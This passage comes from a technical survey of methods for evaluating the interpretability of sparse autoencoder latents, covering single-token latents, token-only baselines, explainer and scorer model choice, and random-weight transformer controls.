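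Cho and colleagues studied the same set of SAEs with a much stricter definition. They required a latent's second-highest activation to be at least 30% below its highest, one word to account for at least 60% of its top 20 activations, and the token to begin a new word. They found 331 such latents at layer 0, where the SAE reads the embeddings before any layer has changed them, and one at layer 8. If the top 20 includes repeated uses of a token as separate entries, a latent equally active on every "told" would fail the first condition.

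With looser thresholds and no requirement that the token begin a word, Cho and colleagues' total rose from 364 latents to 7,171. They report these totals as 1.5% and 29%, but they divide the latents from all 12 layers by the number in a single layer. Out of all 294,912 latents, the shares are 0.1% and 2.4%.

They also looked for latents whose decoder direction is close to one token's embedding. They kept only latents above the 99th percentile in each layer, so this method can never find more than 1% of latents. Their result that most SAE designs have between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token latents mainly reflects this limit.

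Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, counted latents with a high-level meaning rather than single-token latents. They sampled 1,000 latents from an SAE for the open model Qwen3.5-9B. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. Latents without any clear pattern also failed, so the other 82.8% were not all single-token latents.

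Latents that researchers select for an abstract property often respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens or short phrases most associated with each latent. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For example, a latent that detects the word "wait" can be mistaken for one that detects reconsideration of a step.

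### Why SAEs learn them

An SAE's reconstruction error is an average over all the tokens in its training text, so common tokens count for more. If token $t$ makes up a share $p(t)$ of the text and its average error is $E_t$, the total is

$$E = \sum_t p(t)\,E_t$$

If all tokens start with the same error, halving the error on one token that makes up 1% of the text lowers the average error as much as halving it on 1,000 tokens that make up 0.001% each. Dooms and Wilhelm found that short sequences also vary widely in frequency, with some over a million times more frequent than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, the reconstruction error was lower for more common tokens.

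The current token accounts for much of the activation vector, even in later layers. Dooms and Wilhelm compared vectors from ordinary prompts with those that single tokens produce on their own. In more than 20% of cases, the closest match came from the prompt's last token or a near-identical one, even for a Gemma model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Learning a direction for each common token is therefore an efficient way to reduce reconstruction error.

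Cho and colleagues' data partly support this account. At layer 0, about 2.4% of the tokens ranked 1,000 to 10,000 by frequency have a latent of their own, compared with 1.9% of the 1,000 most common tokens and 0.2% of those ranked below 10,000. Rare tokens are much less likely to have their own latent, but the most common tokens have no advantage over those in the middle. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the middle group accounts for 66.5% of the single-token latents and the most common tokens for only 5.7%, but the middle group also contains nine times as many tokens.

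Sparsity provides a second explanation. Ma and colleagues model a reasoning passage as a fixed cue, such as "wait", plus a part that varies with the wording and is spread over many directions. In their model, the sparsity penalty shrinks the coefficient on each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. Suppose the cue and the varying part both have strength 1, the varying part is spread over 1,000 directions, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.1. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.9. The varying part's coefficients are typically only 0.03 before shrinkage, so most become zero, and their bound implies that less than 0.2% of its energy remains. The model is simple and leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, so it shows that sparsity can have this effect but not how often it does.

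### A lookup table beside the SAE

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to supply the part of the vector that depends only on the token separately. They add a table $T$ with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D + T(t)$$

where $t$ is the current token. The encoder stays as it was. Each entry starts as the model's activation vector for that token without any context, and training then adjusts it. The latents no longer have to reproduce this part and can represent what the context adds.

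On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reconstructed the vectors as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents were active on any single token presented alone. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity of 20 latents per SAE from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design, but they warn that the sample is small.

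The table adds about 50,000 vectors to an SAE with about 12,000 latents, so a wider ordinary SAE might do as well. According to a reply in the forum exchange *Do you have a dictionary-size to CE-added plot?*, a tokenized SAE with 8 times as many latents as the model has dimensions still beats an ordinary one with 64 times as many. For GPT-2 Small, that is about 56,000 vectors, including the table, against 49,000, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A bug also kept the tables in that experiment at their starting values, which probably made the tokenized SAEs worse.

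Later work changes the training objective instead. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the latents for high-level content and trains them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Simple classifiers identified the topic of a text more accurately from these SAEs than from ordinary ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Wang and colleagues average the activation vectors over 32 to 512 tokens before applying the SAE, which raised the share of latents that passed their test for high-level meaning from 17.2% to 34.8%.

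All these methods could lower the average interpretability score while improving the SAE, because they remove latents that are easy to describe. An evaluator comparing these methods with ordinary SAEs therefore needs to know how much of each score comes from latents that only track one token.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $A_t$ is the latent's total activation on token $t$ across a set of examples, its token entropy is

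$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_u A_u}$$

If all the activation is on one token, $H$ is 0 bits. A split of 90% and 10% between two tokens gives $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.47$ bits, and an even spread over 16 tokens gives 4 bits. The effective number of tokens is $2^H$, which is 1, 1.4 and 16 in these three cases.

The entropy calculation has to add up the activation for each token first. Cho and colleagues report an average entropy of 2.23 for single-token latents and 2.28 for the others, which makes the measure look useless. Both values are close to 2.30 (ln 10), the entropy of ten equal entries. Cho and colleagues probably treated the ten strongest activations as separate entries, even when several were on the same token.

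Published entropies can also be on different scales. On Heap and colleagues' pages for individual latents, even latents active on all kinds of tokens have entropies of only 0.45 to 0.65. In bits, that would mean nearly all the activation was on one token, so they probably rescaled the values. Using the strongest activations, as Heap and colleagues do, can also make a latent look narrower than it is. With 40 examples that each activate on one token, $H$ can't exceed 5.3 bits.

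Low entropy doesn't always mean a latent ignores context. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent's top three passages all contain "Economic Development", and the latent activates mostly on "Development". If it is inactive on other uses of that word, the model must have carried information forward from "Economic". The entropy would be the same whether or not the latent is active on those other uses. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a latent uses context either. A latent that is equally active on each of the ten digits has an entropy of 3.3 bits but could be reproduced by a list of ten tokens.

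### A token-only baseline

A more direct test is to predict the latent's activation from the current token alone. The evaluator first computes the average activation on each token in one body of text, an average that Ma and colleagues use to rank tokens:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{n:\,t_n=t} a_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation at position $n$, $t_n$ is the token there, and $N_t$ is how often $t$ occurs. The baseline predicts $m_t$ for every occurrence of $t$ in the test passages. The test passages must be separate from the first text, because otherwise the baseline would perfectly predict the activation on any token that occurs only once. For tokens missing from the first text, the overall average activation is a reasonable prediction.

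With enough text from the same source, the baseline's correlation with the real activations is

$$r_{\text{token}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}$$

and no rule that uses only the current token can do better. If a latent is active at constant strength on a share $f$ of the occurrences of some rare tokens, and on nothing else, this is approximately $\sqrt{f}$. The invented latents below show how the baseline complements entropy:

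| Latent | Token entropy | Token-only correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every "trainers" | 0 bits | 1.00 |
| Every digit, equally often | 3.3 bits | 1.00 |
| One in five uses of "stop" | 0 bits | 0.45 |
| One in 20 uses of each of 16 words | 4 bits | 0.22 |

The evaluator should test the baseline on the same items as the scorer. For detection, the baseline can rank passages by their highest $m_t$, and for fuzzing, by the average $m_t$ of the marked tokens. Each ranking gives an AUROC that the evaluator can compare with the scorer's.

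A baseline score near 1 may result from the choice of test items. With random negatives, the baseline will score almost perfectly even for the "stop" latent, which depends on context. Adding near misses, which are passages where "stop" appears but the latent is inactive, solves this. In fuzzing, the evaluator can put the incorrect marks on those inactive uses, so that the token alone no longer shows which marks are correct. If a large corpus contains no inactive uses of a latent's token, the latent really is a single-token latent.

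The simplest report gives the average score, the average baseline and the difference. Suppose SAE A has a mean simulation score of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.78, while SAE B has 0.72 and 0.50. A has the higher score, but B's descriptions provide much better evidence that its latents respond to context.

The difference can understate what a description adds, because the baseline has the exact average for every token and the scorer has only a sentence. A regression of the real activations on both sets of predictions corrects for this. If $r_d$ is the simulation score and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, adding the description to the baseline raises the share of variance explained by

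$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_d - \rho\, r_{\text{token}})^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $r_d = 0.7$, $r_{\text{token}} = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the description scores below the baseline but still adds 0.08 to the 0.64 of the variance that the baseline explains.

Beating the baseline shows that more than the current token matters, but the extra information may be just the previous word. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for common pairs is a good reason to compute a second baseline, using averages for pairs of tokens. This baseline needs much more text, because most pairs are rare. Ma and colleagues ranked only pairs that occurred at least three times.

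### Why token latents can still matter

A model has to represent the current token, so a latent for "trainers" can accurately describe what an early layer represents. Cho and colleagues tested whether such latents affect the model's output. They subtracted one latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that token as the next word. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, the score fell significantly more than it did for comparison latents with similar activation strength.

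Part of this result may come from how they chose the latents, whose decoder directions point towards the token's embedding. But in most of the layers they checked, the effect was also significant when compared with latents that had similar alignment. The effect was usually small, and only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns changed the score by more than 0.1. The measure also captures only whether the model becomes less likely to repeat the token, which is a minor use of knowing the current token. Their other test is more relevant to early layers, where removing a latent disrupted the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as in late layers.

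Token information can also be part of a richer feature. In the discussion of their forum post, *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm describe removing the single-token directions from the encoders of some SAEs. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge would normally activate on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. After the removal, such latents tended not to activate on the words themselves, which made them harder to interpret.

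Discarding every latent with a high token-only baseline would be a mistake. At layer 0, an accurate SAE should produce baselines near 1, because the vectors there contain little besides the token and its position. In a late layer, a baseline near 1 means that the latent's score is not evidence that it captures anything the model computed from context.

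## Choosing the models that write and judge the descriptions

An interpretability score depends on three things at once: the latent, the explainer and the scorer. A stronger explainer can find a pattern that a weaker one misses, and a stronger scorer can apply the same description more accurately. Either change raises an SAE's average score without any change in its latents, as in these invented detection scores:

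| What the latent is active on | Both models weak | Strong explainer only | Strong scorer only | Both models strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Drug doses and chess openings | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Polite refusals | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The weak explainer describes the second latent as "drug doses", and the strong explainer adds "or chess openings". For the third latent, the weak explainer writes "formal language", which doesn't help any scorer much. The strong explainer writes "polite refusals", but only the strong scorer recognises these reliably. Switching to the strong explainer raises the mean score by 0.07 with the weak scorer and 0.15 with the strong one, so a weak scorer can hide much of an improvement in the descriptions.

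### How much the explainer matters

In the original work on GPT-2 neurons, OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capability, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on this work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the improvement as slow. They add that larger scorers also simulated neurons better, though not as well as people.

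Paulo and colleagues give figures for SAE latents. They varied the explainer in one comparison and the scorer in another. These are the median scores for fuzzing, detection and simulation, in that order:

| Model | As explainer | As scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.33 |
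| Person | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.36 | not tested |

Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B model raises fuzzing and detection scores by 0.04 to 0.06, and replacing the 70B model with Claude adds almost nothing. With about 500 latents, a median score has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the differences between Claude and Llama 70B as explainers could be due to chance.

The 8B model's fuzzing and detection results are identical in the two comparisons, including the quartiles. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other. The table therefore can't show whether a small model worsens results more as the explainer or as the scorer.

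Human descriptions did no better than Llama 70B's on fuzzing and detection but clearly better on simulation, although they covered only 100 latents. Fuzzing and detection are probably too easy for more precise descriptions to score higher. If so, the gains level off partly because the tests are too easy, not only because the best explainers have no patterns left to find.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a set of four tests for descriptions, found that scores kept rising with stronger explainers. Clarity, their strictest test of wording, measures whether texts written from the description activate the latent. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, clarity was 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B as the explainer, 0.50 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 with GPT-4o. The smallest model scored lower partly because it failed to keep to the required answer format, so evaluators should report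 how many answers were unusable. GPT-4o mini judged all the descriptions, including its own, which scored 0.58. A preference for its own style could explain some of GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama 3.3 70B.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Adding 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, a slightly larger gain than replacing Llama 70B with GPT-4o. An explainer's strength also depends on more than its size. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internal features explained them better than other models did, including more capable ones.

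Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their results don't show where the gains level off for current models. A pilot on 100 latents that replaces one model at a time would show whether an old score still holds with newer models.

### How much the scorer matters

EleutherAI found that larger scorers gave higher scores to the same descriptions. Scores from scorers of different sizes were correlated, so EleutherAI suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's results into another's. An expensive scorer may not be worth the money for fuzzing, since Paulo and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about nine times as much as Llama 70B, and the two gave the same median score.

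Puri and colleagues tested the judging step separately. Several models rated whether a passage expressed a description clearly, partly or not at all, and GPT-4o's ratings served as the reference. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-4o:

| Model | GPT-4o: not at all | GPT-4o: partly | GPT-4o: clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
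| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |

Llama 8B found at least some trace of the description in 18% of the passages where GPT-4o found none. At realistic base rates, these false positives can outnumber the correct matches. Because the reference judgments come from GPT-4o, also a language model, a better judge would be marked wrong wherever it corrected GPT-4o's mistakes.

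### Descriptions joined by "or"

A strong explainer can also raise scores by listing unrelated triggers. For example, one latent in Paulo and colleagues' work responds to buffers and "Buffy", and its higher-scoring description mentions spatial or temporal separation, enthusiasts and a television character. The latent may be responding to the letters "buff", a much simpler pattern that the description doesn't state.

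Simple arithmetic shows why lists do well. Suppose each clause $i$ of a description covers a share $r_i$ of the activating passages and a share $F_i$ of the others, with no overlap between clauses. The balanced accuracy is then

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_i (r_i - F_i)\right)$$

Each clause raises the score if it covers a larger share of the activating passages than of the others ($r_i > F_i$). A list of ten unrelated topics, each covering 8% of activating passages and 0.1% of the others, would score 0.895.

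Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore length and say they plan to change this, because they consider shorter descriptions more useful. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each clause. A clause then raises the score only if $r_i - F_i > 2\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.02$ it has to cover more than 4% of activating passages. The choice of $\lambda$ is arbitrary, however. Counting words instead of clauses would penalise precision, because "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is longer than "various nouns" but far more specific.

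Evaluators can also count a neuron's separate meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that using a single description for a neuron with several unrelated triggers produces vague generalisations. Its method splits a compound description into its parts, groups them into distinct meanings, and revises each description by checking it against the neuron's activations. Reporting the number of meanings next to the score shows readers when a description is a list of separate meanings.

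An evaluator can also measure how much lists contribute, for example by combining the activating passages of two unrelated latents and running the whole pipeline as if they came from one latent. If these artificial pairs score nearly as high as real latents, a high score is no evidence that a latent tracks a single concept.

### Selecting descriptions by their score

Some pipelines write several descriptions per latent and keep the one with the highest score. If five descriptions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will exceed their true accuracy by about 1.16 standard errors on average. At an accuracy of 0.75, this gain is about 0.04 with 200 test passages and 0.11 with 20. Scoring the chosen description on new passages removes it.

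New passages don't help if the scoring method is biased. Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues tested this model's neuron descriptions and found that many with high simulation scores matched some of the strongest activations poorly. The problem was worse in the top 10% by simulation score than in the whole sample.

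Using one model in both roles carries a similar risk, because the scorer may understand a vague phrase as the explainer meant it when a person would not. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's researchers checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* independently tested GPT-4's descriptions of the same neurons and found high error rates even among the descriptions with the highest confidence.

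### Swapping the two roles

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much a result can depend on which model does which job. It compares standard SAEs with modified ones. In many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activation vectors, and the modified SAEs are trained with this direction removed. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small 24B scored them, and then the two models exchanged roles. These are the average detection AUROCs for GPT-2, where "important" means the 100 latents whose removal most harms the model's predictions:

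| Latents | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Important, standard SAE | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| Important, modified SAE | 0.727 | 0.715 |
| Random, standard SAE | 0.753 | 0.714 |
| Random, modified SAE | 0.757 | 0.720 |

The modification appears to raise the important latents' scores by 0.257 (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.313) with Qwen as the explainer and by 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092) with Mistral. Against harder negatives (passages that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction), the scores rise from 0.411 to 0.633 with Qwen but fall from 0.629 to 0.619 with Mistral.

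Exchanging the writing and judging roles raises the score of the important latents in the standard SAE by 0.195 but lowers that of the random ones by 0.039, so a calibration curve that applies a single correction would not fit both groups.

Against random negatives, the important latents' scores rose in both arrangements for GPT-2, all three Pythia models tested and Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell in both for Llama 3.1 8B. The claim that the modification helps in the first five models therefore holds in either arrangement, but the size of the benefit depends on which arrangement is used.

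A swap can miss a large effect if one model is better at both jobs. Let $\alpha_e$ be the contribution of explainer $e$ and $\beta_c$ that of scorer $c$, and suppose that they simply add up. The difference between the two arrangements of models $A$ and $B$ is

$$s_{AB} - s_{BA} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) - (\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

where the first subscript is the explainer and the second is the scorer. If $A$ is equally superior in both roles, the difference is zero. In the invented example at the start of this section, the two mixed arrangements average 0.78 and 0.75, although replacing both weak models adds 0.18. Running all four combinations separates the two contributions. It also shows whether each model favours its own descriptions, which would make $s_{AA} + s_{BB}$ larger than $s_{AB} + s_{BA}$.

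Routine comparisons between SAEs should at least use the same explainer, scorer and prompts throughout and report their exact versions. The reporting checklist by van der Ben and colleagues leaves out the scorer. They found agreement for detection across explainers and paraphrases, but this doesn't show what happens when the scorer changes.

### Bad description or bad latent?

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that there is no clear pattern. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to help tell these apart. It has four measures:

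- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts from the description, and the evaluator checks whether they activate the latent more than random passages do.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural passages for how well they fit the description, and the evaluator checks whether those that fit have higher activations than those that don't.
- **Purity.** This is the score that van der Ben and colleagues also used. It is high if the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit.
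- **Faithfulness.** The evaluator strengthens or reverses the latent's activation and measures how much more often the model's output expresses the description.

Clarity and responsiveness use $|2\,\text{AUROC}-1|$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation in either direction. An SAE implementation needs to count each tie as half, because the printed formula counts ties as zero and would give a perfect score to a latent that is inactive on every text.

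One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close to the right idea. Clarity is low because of the description, since most texts about belts don't contain the expression. Another unit responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its clarity and purity are both low, mostly because of the unit itself rather than its description.

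These patterns are only suggestive. Purity is also low for a unit whose description is too broad, and clarity can be low even for an accurate description if the latent has low sensitivity. Rewriting the description and scoring it again is a more direct test, because a large improvement shows that the first description was at fault. However, FADE doesn't identify compound descriptions, because Puri and colleagues deliberately allow a latent to represent several unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all.

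The measures can also lead to different conclusions about SAE width. When Puri and colleagues moved from an SAE with 16,000 latents to one with 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that the wider SAE's concepts are narrower and harder for the explainer to put into words. Paulo and colleagues' wider SAE had higher fuzzing and detection scores, but they used random negatives, which rarely lower the score of an imprecise description.

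### Scoring latents without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explainer. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't activate it. The active tokens are marked, and the intruder has a similar number of marks on random tokens. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

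The two researchers did the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They averaged 65% accuracy, or 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Across latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This is higher than the 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing scores and human ratings, but in that study the people and the model did different tasks.

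Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, a method that takes less compute. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures whether new activating passages lie closer to known activating passages than to non-activating ones. Its correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48, probably because the vectors reflect the whole passage and contain little information about which tokens are marked.

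A latent with several triggers can score lower in intruder detection than in detection, where a compound description can cover all of them. Suppose half of a latent's activating passages are about drug doses and half about chess openings. In half of all tests, the four activating passages will split three to one, so both the intruder and the lone passage on its topic will look odd. If the judge guesses between them in these cases and is otherwise right, its accuracy is 75%, whereas the description "drug doses or chess openings" could score 100% in detection. But 75% is above the human average, so a high intruder score doesn't prove that a latent has a single meaning.

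Most of the other confounds remain. The corpus still determines which passages are available. The intruders activate other latents rather than being near misses, so a judge can often reject them by topic. A single-token latent is very easy to recognise when four passages have "trainers" marked. The marks can also reveal the answer, because random ones may fall on tokens that nobody would pick out, such as "of" or half a word.

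### When a weak model hides a real pattern

The judge's strength also matters. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27% accuracy in intruder detection. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the latents were close to uninterpretable, although people could find the intruder in most tests. Even Claude tended to find latents less interpretable than the researchers did.

Weak explainers cause the same error. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token examples to miss latents that depend on longer contexts, and they note that using longer examples would require either showing fewer of them or using a much more powerful explainer. OpenAI also suggests that a neuron may represent a concept people have no word for.

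Comparing intruder detection with an ordinary score helps locate the problem. If a judge can find the intruder but the description scores badly, the explainer probably missed the pattern or couldn't express it. If both scores are low, a person or a stronger model should examine a sample before the evaluator calls the latents uninterpretable.

Sometimes the explainer needs different information rather than more ability. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on unrelated function words and punctuation. Llama 3 70B found no clear pattern in them until it also received a list of the next words that the latent makes more likely, such as "her" and "she". It then described the latent as promoting female pronouns. This correct description could still score badly in detection, because the scorer would have to identify where the original model was about to predict such a pronoun.

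## Running the same evaluation on a transformer with random weights

An evaluator can check for several confounds at once by repeating the whole evaluation on a random transformer, which has the same design as the trained model but randomly drawn weights, so it has learned nothing from text. If its latents score as well as the trained model's, a high score alone can't show that training produced what the latents track. Heap and colleagues ran this comparison on five sizes of Pythia and found that the trained and random models scored about equally well, although their latents were of different kinds.

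### What the comparison can establish

Suppose 60% of a trained model's latents score above 0.8. If 5% of the random transformer's latents do, a score above 0.8 is twelve times as likely for a latent from the trained model, which makes it good evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned. If 55% do, it is 1.09 times as likely, and the score is almost no evidence of learning.

The two models can get equal scores even if they contain different things. One latent can score 0.95 because it tracks the word "vegetables", and another because it tracks sarcasm. The comparison tests only whether the score is evidence of learning. Even if the scores are equal, the SAE may have found something learned that another measure might reveal.

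This control trains an SAE normally on the activations of a language model with random weights. It also differs from the control used by Paulo and colleagues, who scored an SAE whose own weights were random.

### The precedent in image classifiers

The idea comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained classifier's maps with those it produced after they randomised its weights. One test, cascading randomisation, started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random. The other, independent randomisation, randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

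Some methods passed, including simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score. These maps looked very different once the weights were random. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when the entire network was random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods can't help debug a model, because their output doesn't depend on what the model learned.

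Their results for other methods depended on how they compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values in the old and new maps stayed high. When they included the sign of each value, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. One measure can therefore miss a change that another detects easily, and this was also true of SAE scores.

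Later work showed that the test's outcome also depends on the set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on the randomisation technique. A failure on one dataset with one kind of random weights is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but not enough to reject it.

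The test is less direct for SAEs than for saliency maps. A saliency map for a given image exists before and after randomisation, so an evaluator can compare the two pixel by pixel. SAEs trained on different models have no matching latents, so the evaluator can compare only the distributions of scores.

### A one-layer model in which the random version scored higher

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this control in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. For the random model, they shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement.

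Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether the latents reflected the model or just the text. Many of the random model's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

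The automated score didn't support this conclusion. Anthropic's Claude wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations, and the random model's latents had the higher median score. Bricken and colleagues explain this by splitting the latents into two groups. They called a latent "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random model had more of these latents, and they were purer, with the same token active even in their weakest examples. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher, and the random model scored about as low as ordinary neurons.

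The choice of test items probably helped the random model. Of the 60 passages in each test, 20 contained the latent's top tokens in other contexts. If a latent responds to "the" only in mathematical text, a vague description of it will get these passages wrong. A latent that responds to a single token in any context is active on these passages too, so they don't make its test harder.

Two other measures favoured the trained model. Human raters scored its latents higher, and Claude was better at using the descriptions to predict which next tokens a latent makes more likely, with a median accuracy of 0.74 for the trained model and 0.50 (chance) for the random one. The difference in accuracy was inevitable because shuffling also destroyed the weights that connect the latents to the output. This explains part of the difference in human ratings too, since the raters' points system included effects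 on the output.

### Chess and Othello models

Latents from the trained model scored clearly higher than those from the random-weight model when researchers tested them against known facts instead of written descriptions. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, so they have to infer where the pieces are. The evaluator can then check the latents against facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

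Coverage is the average F1 score of the best latent for each fact. Board reconstruction uses only latents that identify a fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, and measures how well these latents recover the positions in 1,000 other games. The table shows the best result for each method, with ordinary probes trained on the model's activations for comparison:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
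|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model's coverage of 0.27 in Othello doesn't necessarily mean that it represents the board. For a fact that is true in a fraction $p$ of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.26 if $p$ is 0.15. Picking the best of thousands of latents for each fact raises coverage further. Reconstruction is less vulnerable to these effects because it tests the latents on new games, and the random models score almost zero on it.

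The result shows that the random-model control can distinguish the trained model from the random one if the score depends on something the model had to compute. Karvonen and colleagues also found many latents that tracked only surface properties of the moves, but these don't raise their scores. However, researchers have to choose the facts in advance, and nobody has a list of such facts for ordinary text, so SAE evaluations rely on descriptions.

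### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues applied the control to larger models of ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
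| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | Random values from which training started | Random values from which training started |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The two re-randomised versions keep the overall size of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from their size at step 0. In all three random models, "trainers" still has the same input vector every time, even if that vector is random. The noise control removes this consistency. Its layers are fully trained, but their input contains no information about the text, so Heap and colleagues expected its latents to score at chance.

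Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, from 32,768 in the smallest model to 262,144 in the largest, and 32 latents were active on each token. The smaller models had an SAE at every layer, the 1-billion-parameter model at every second layer, and the largest at every fourth. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE for fuzzing, and the later version of the paper adds detection. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B was both explainer and scorer.

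### Scores by layer and model size

The random models' AUROCs were close to the trained model's at every size, and both were far above the noise control's. Scores rose with model size except in the noise control. In the three smallest models, scores fell from early to late layers. They did not decline overall in the 1-billion-parameter model, and in the largest model, only the trained version's scores seemed to fall in later layers.

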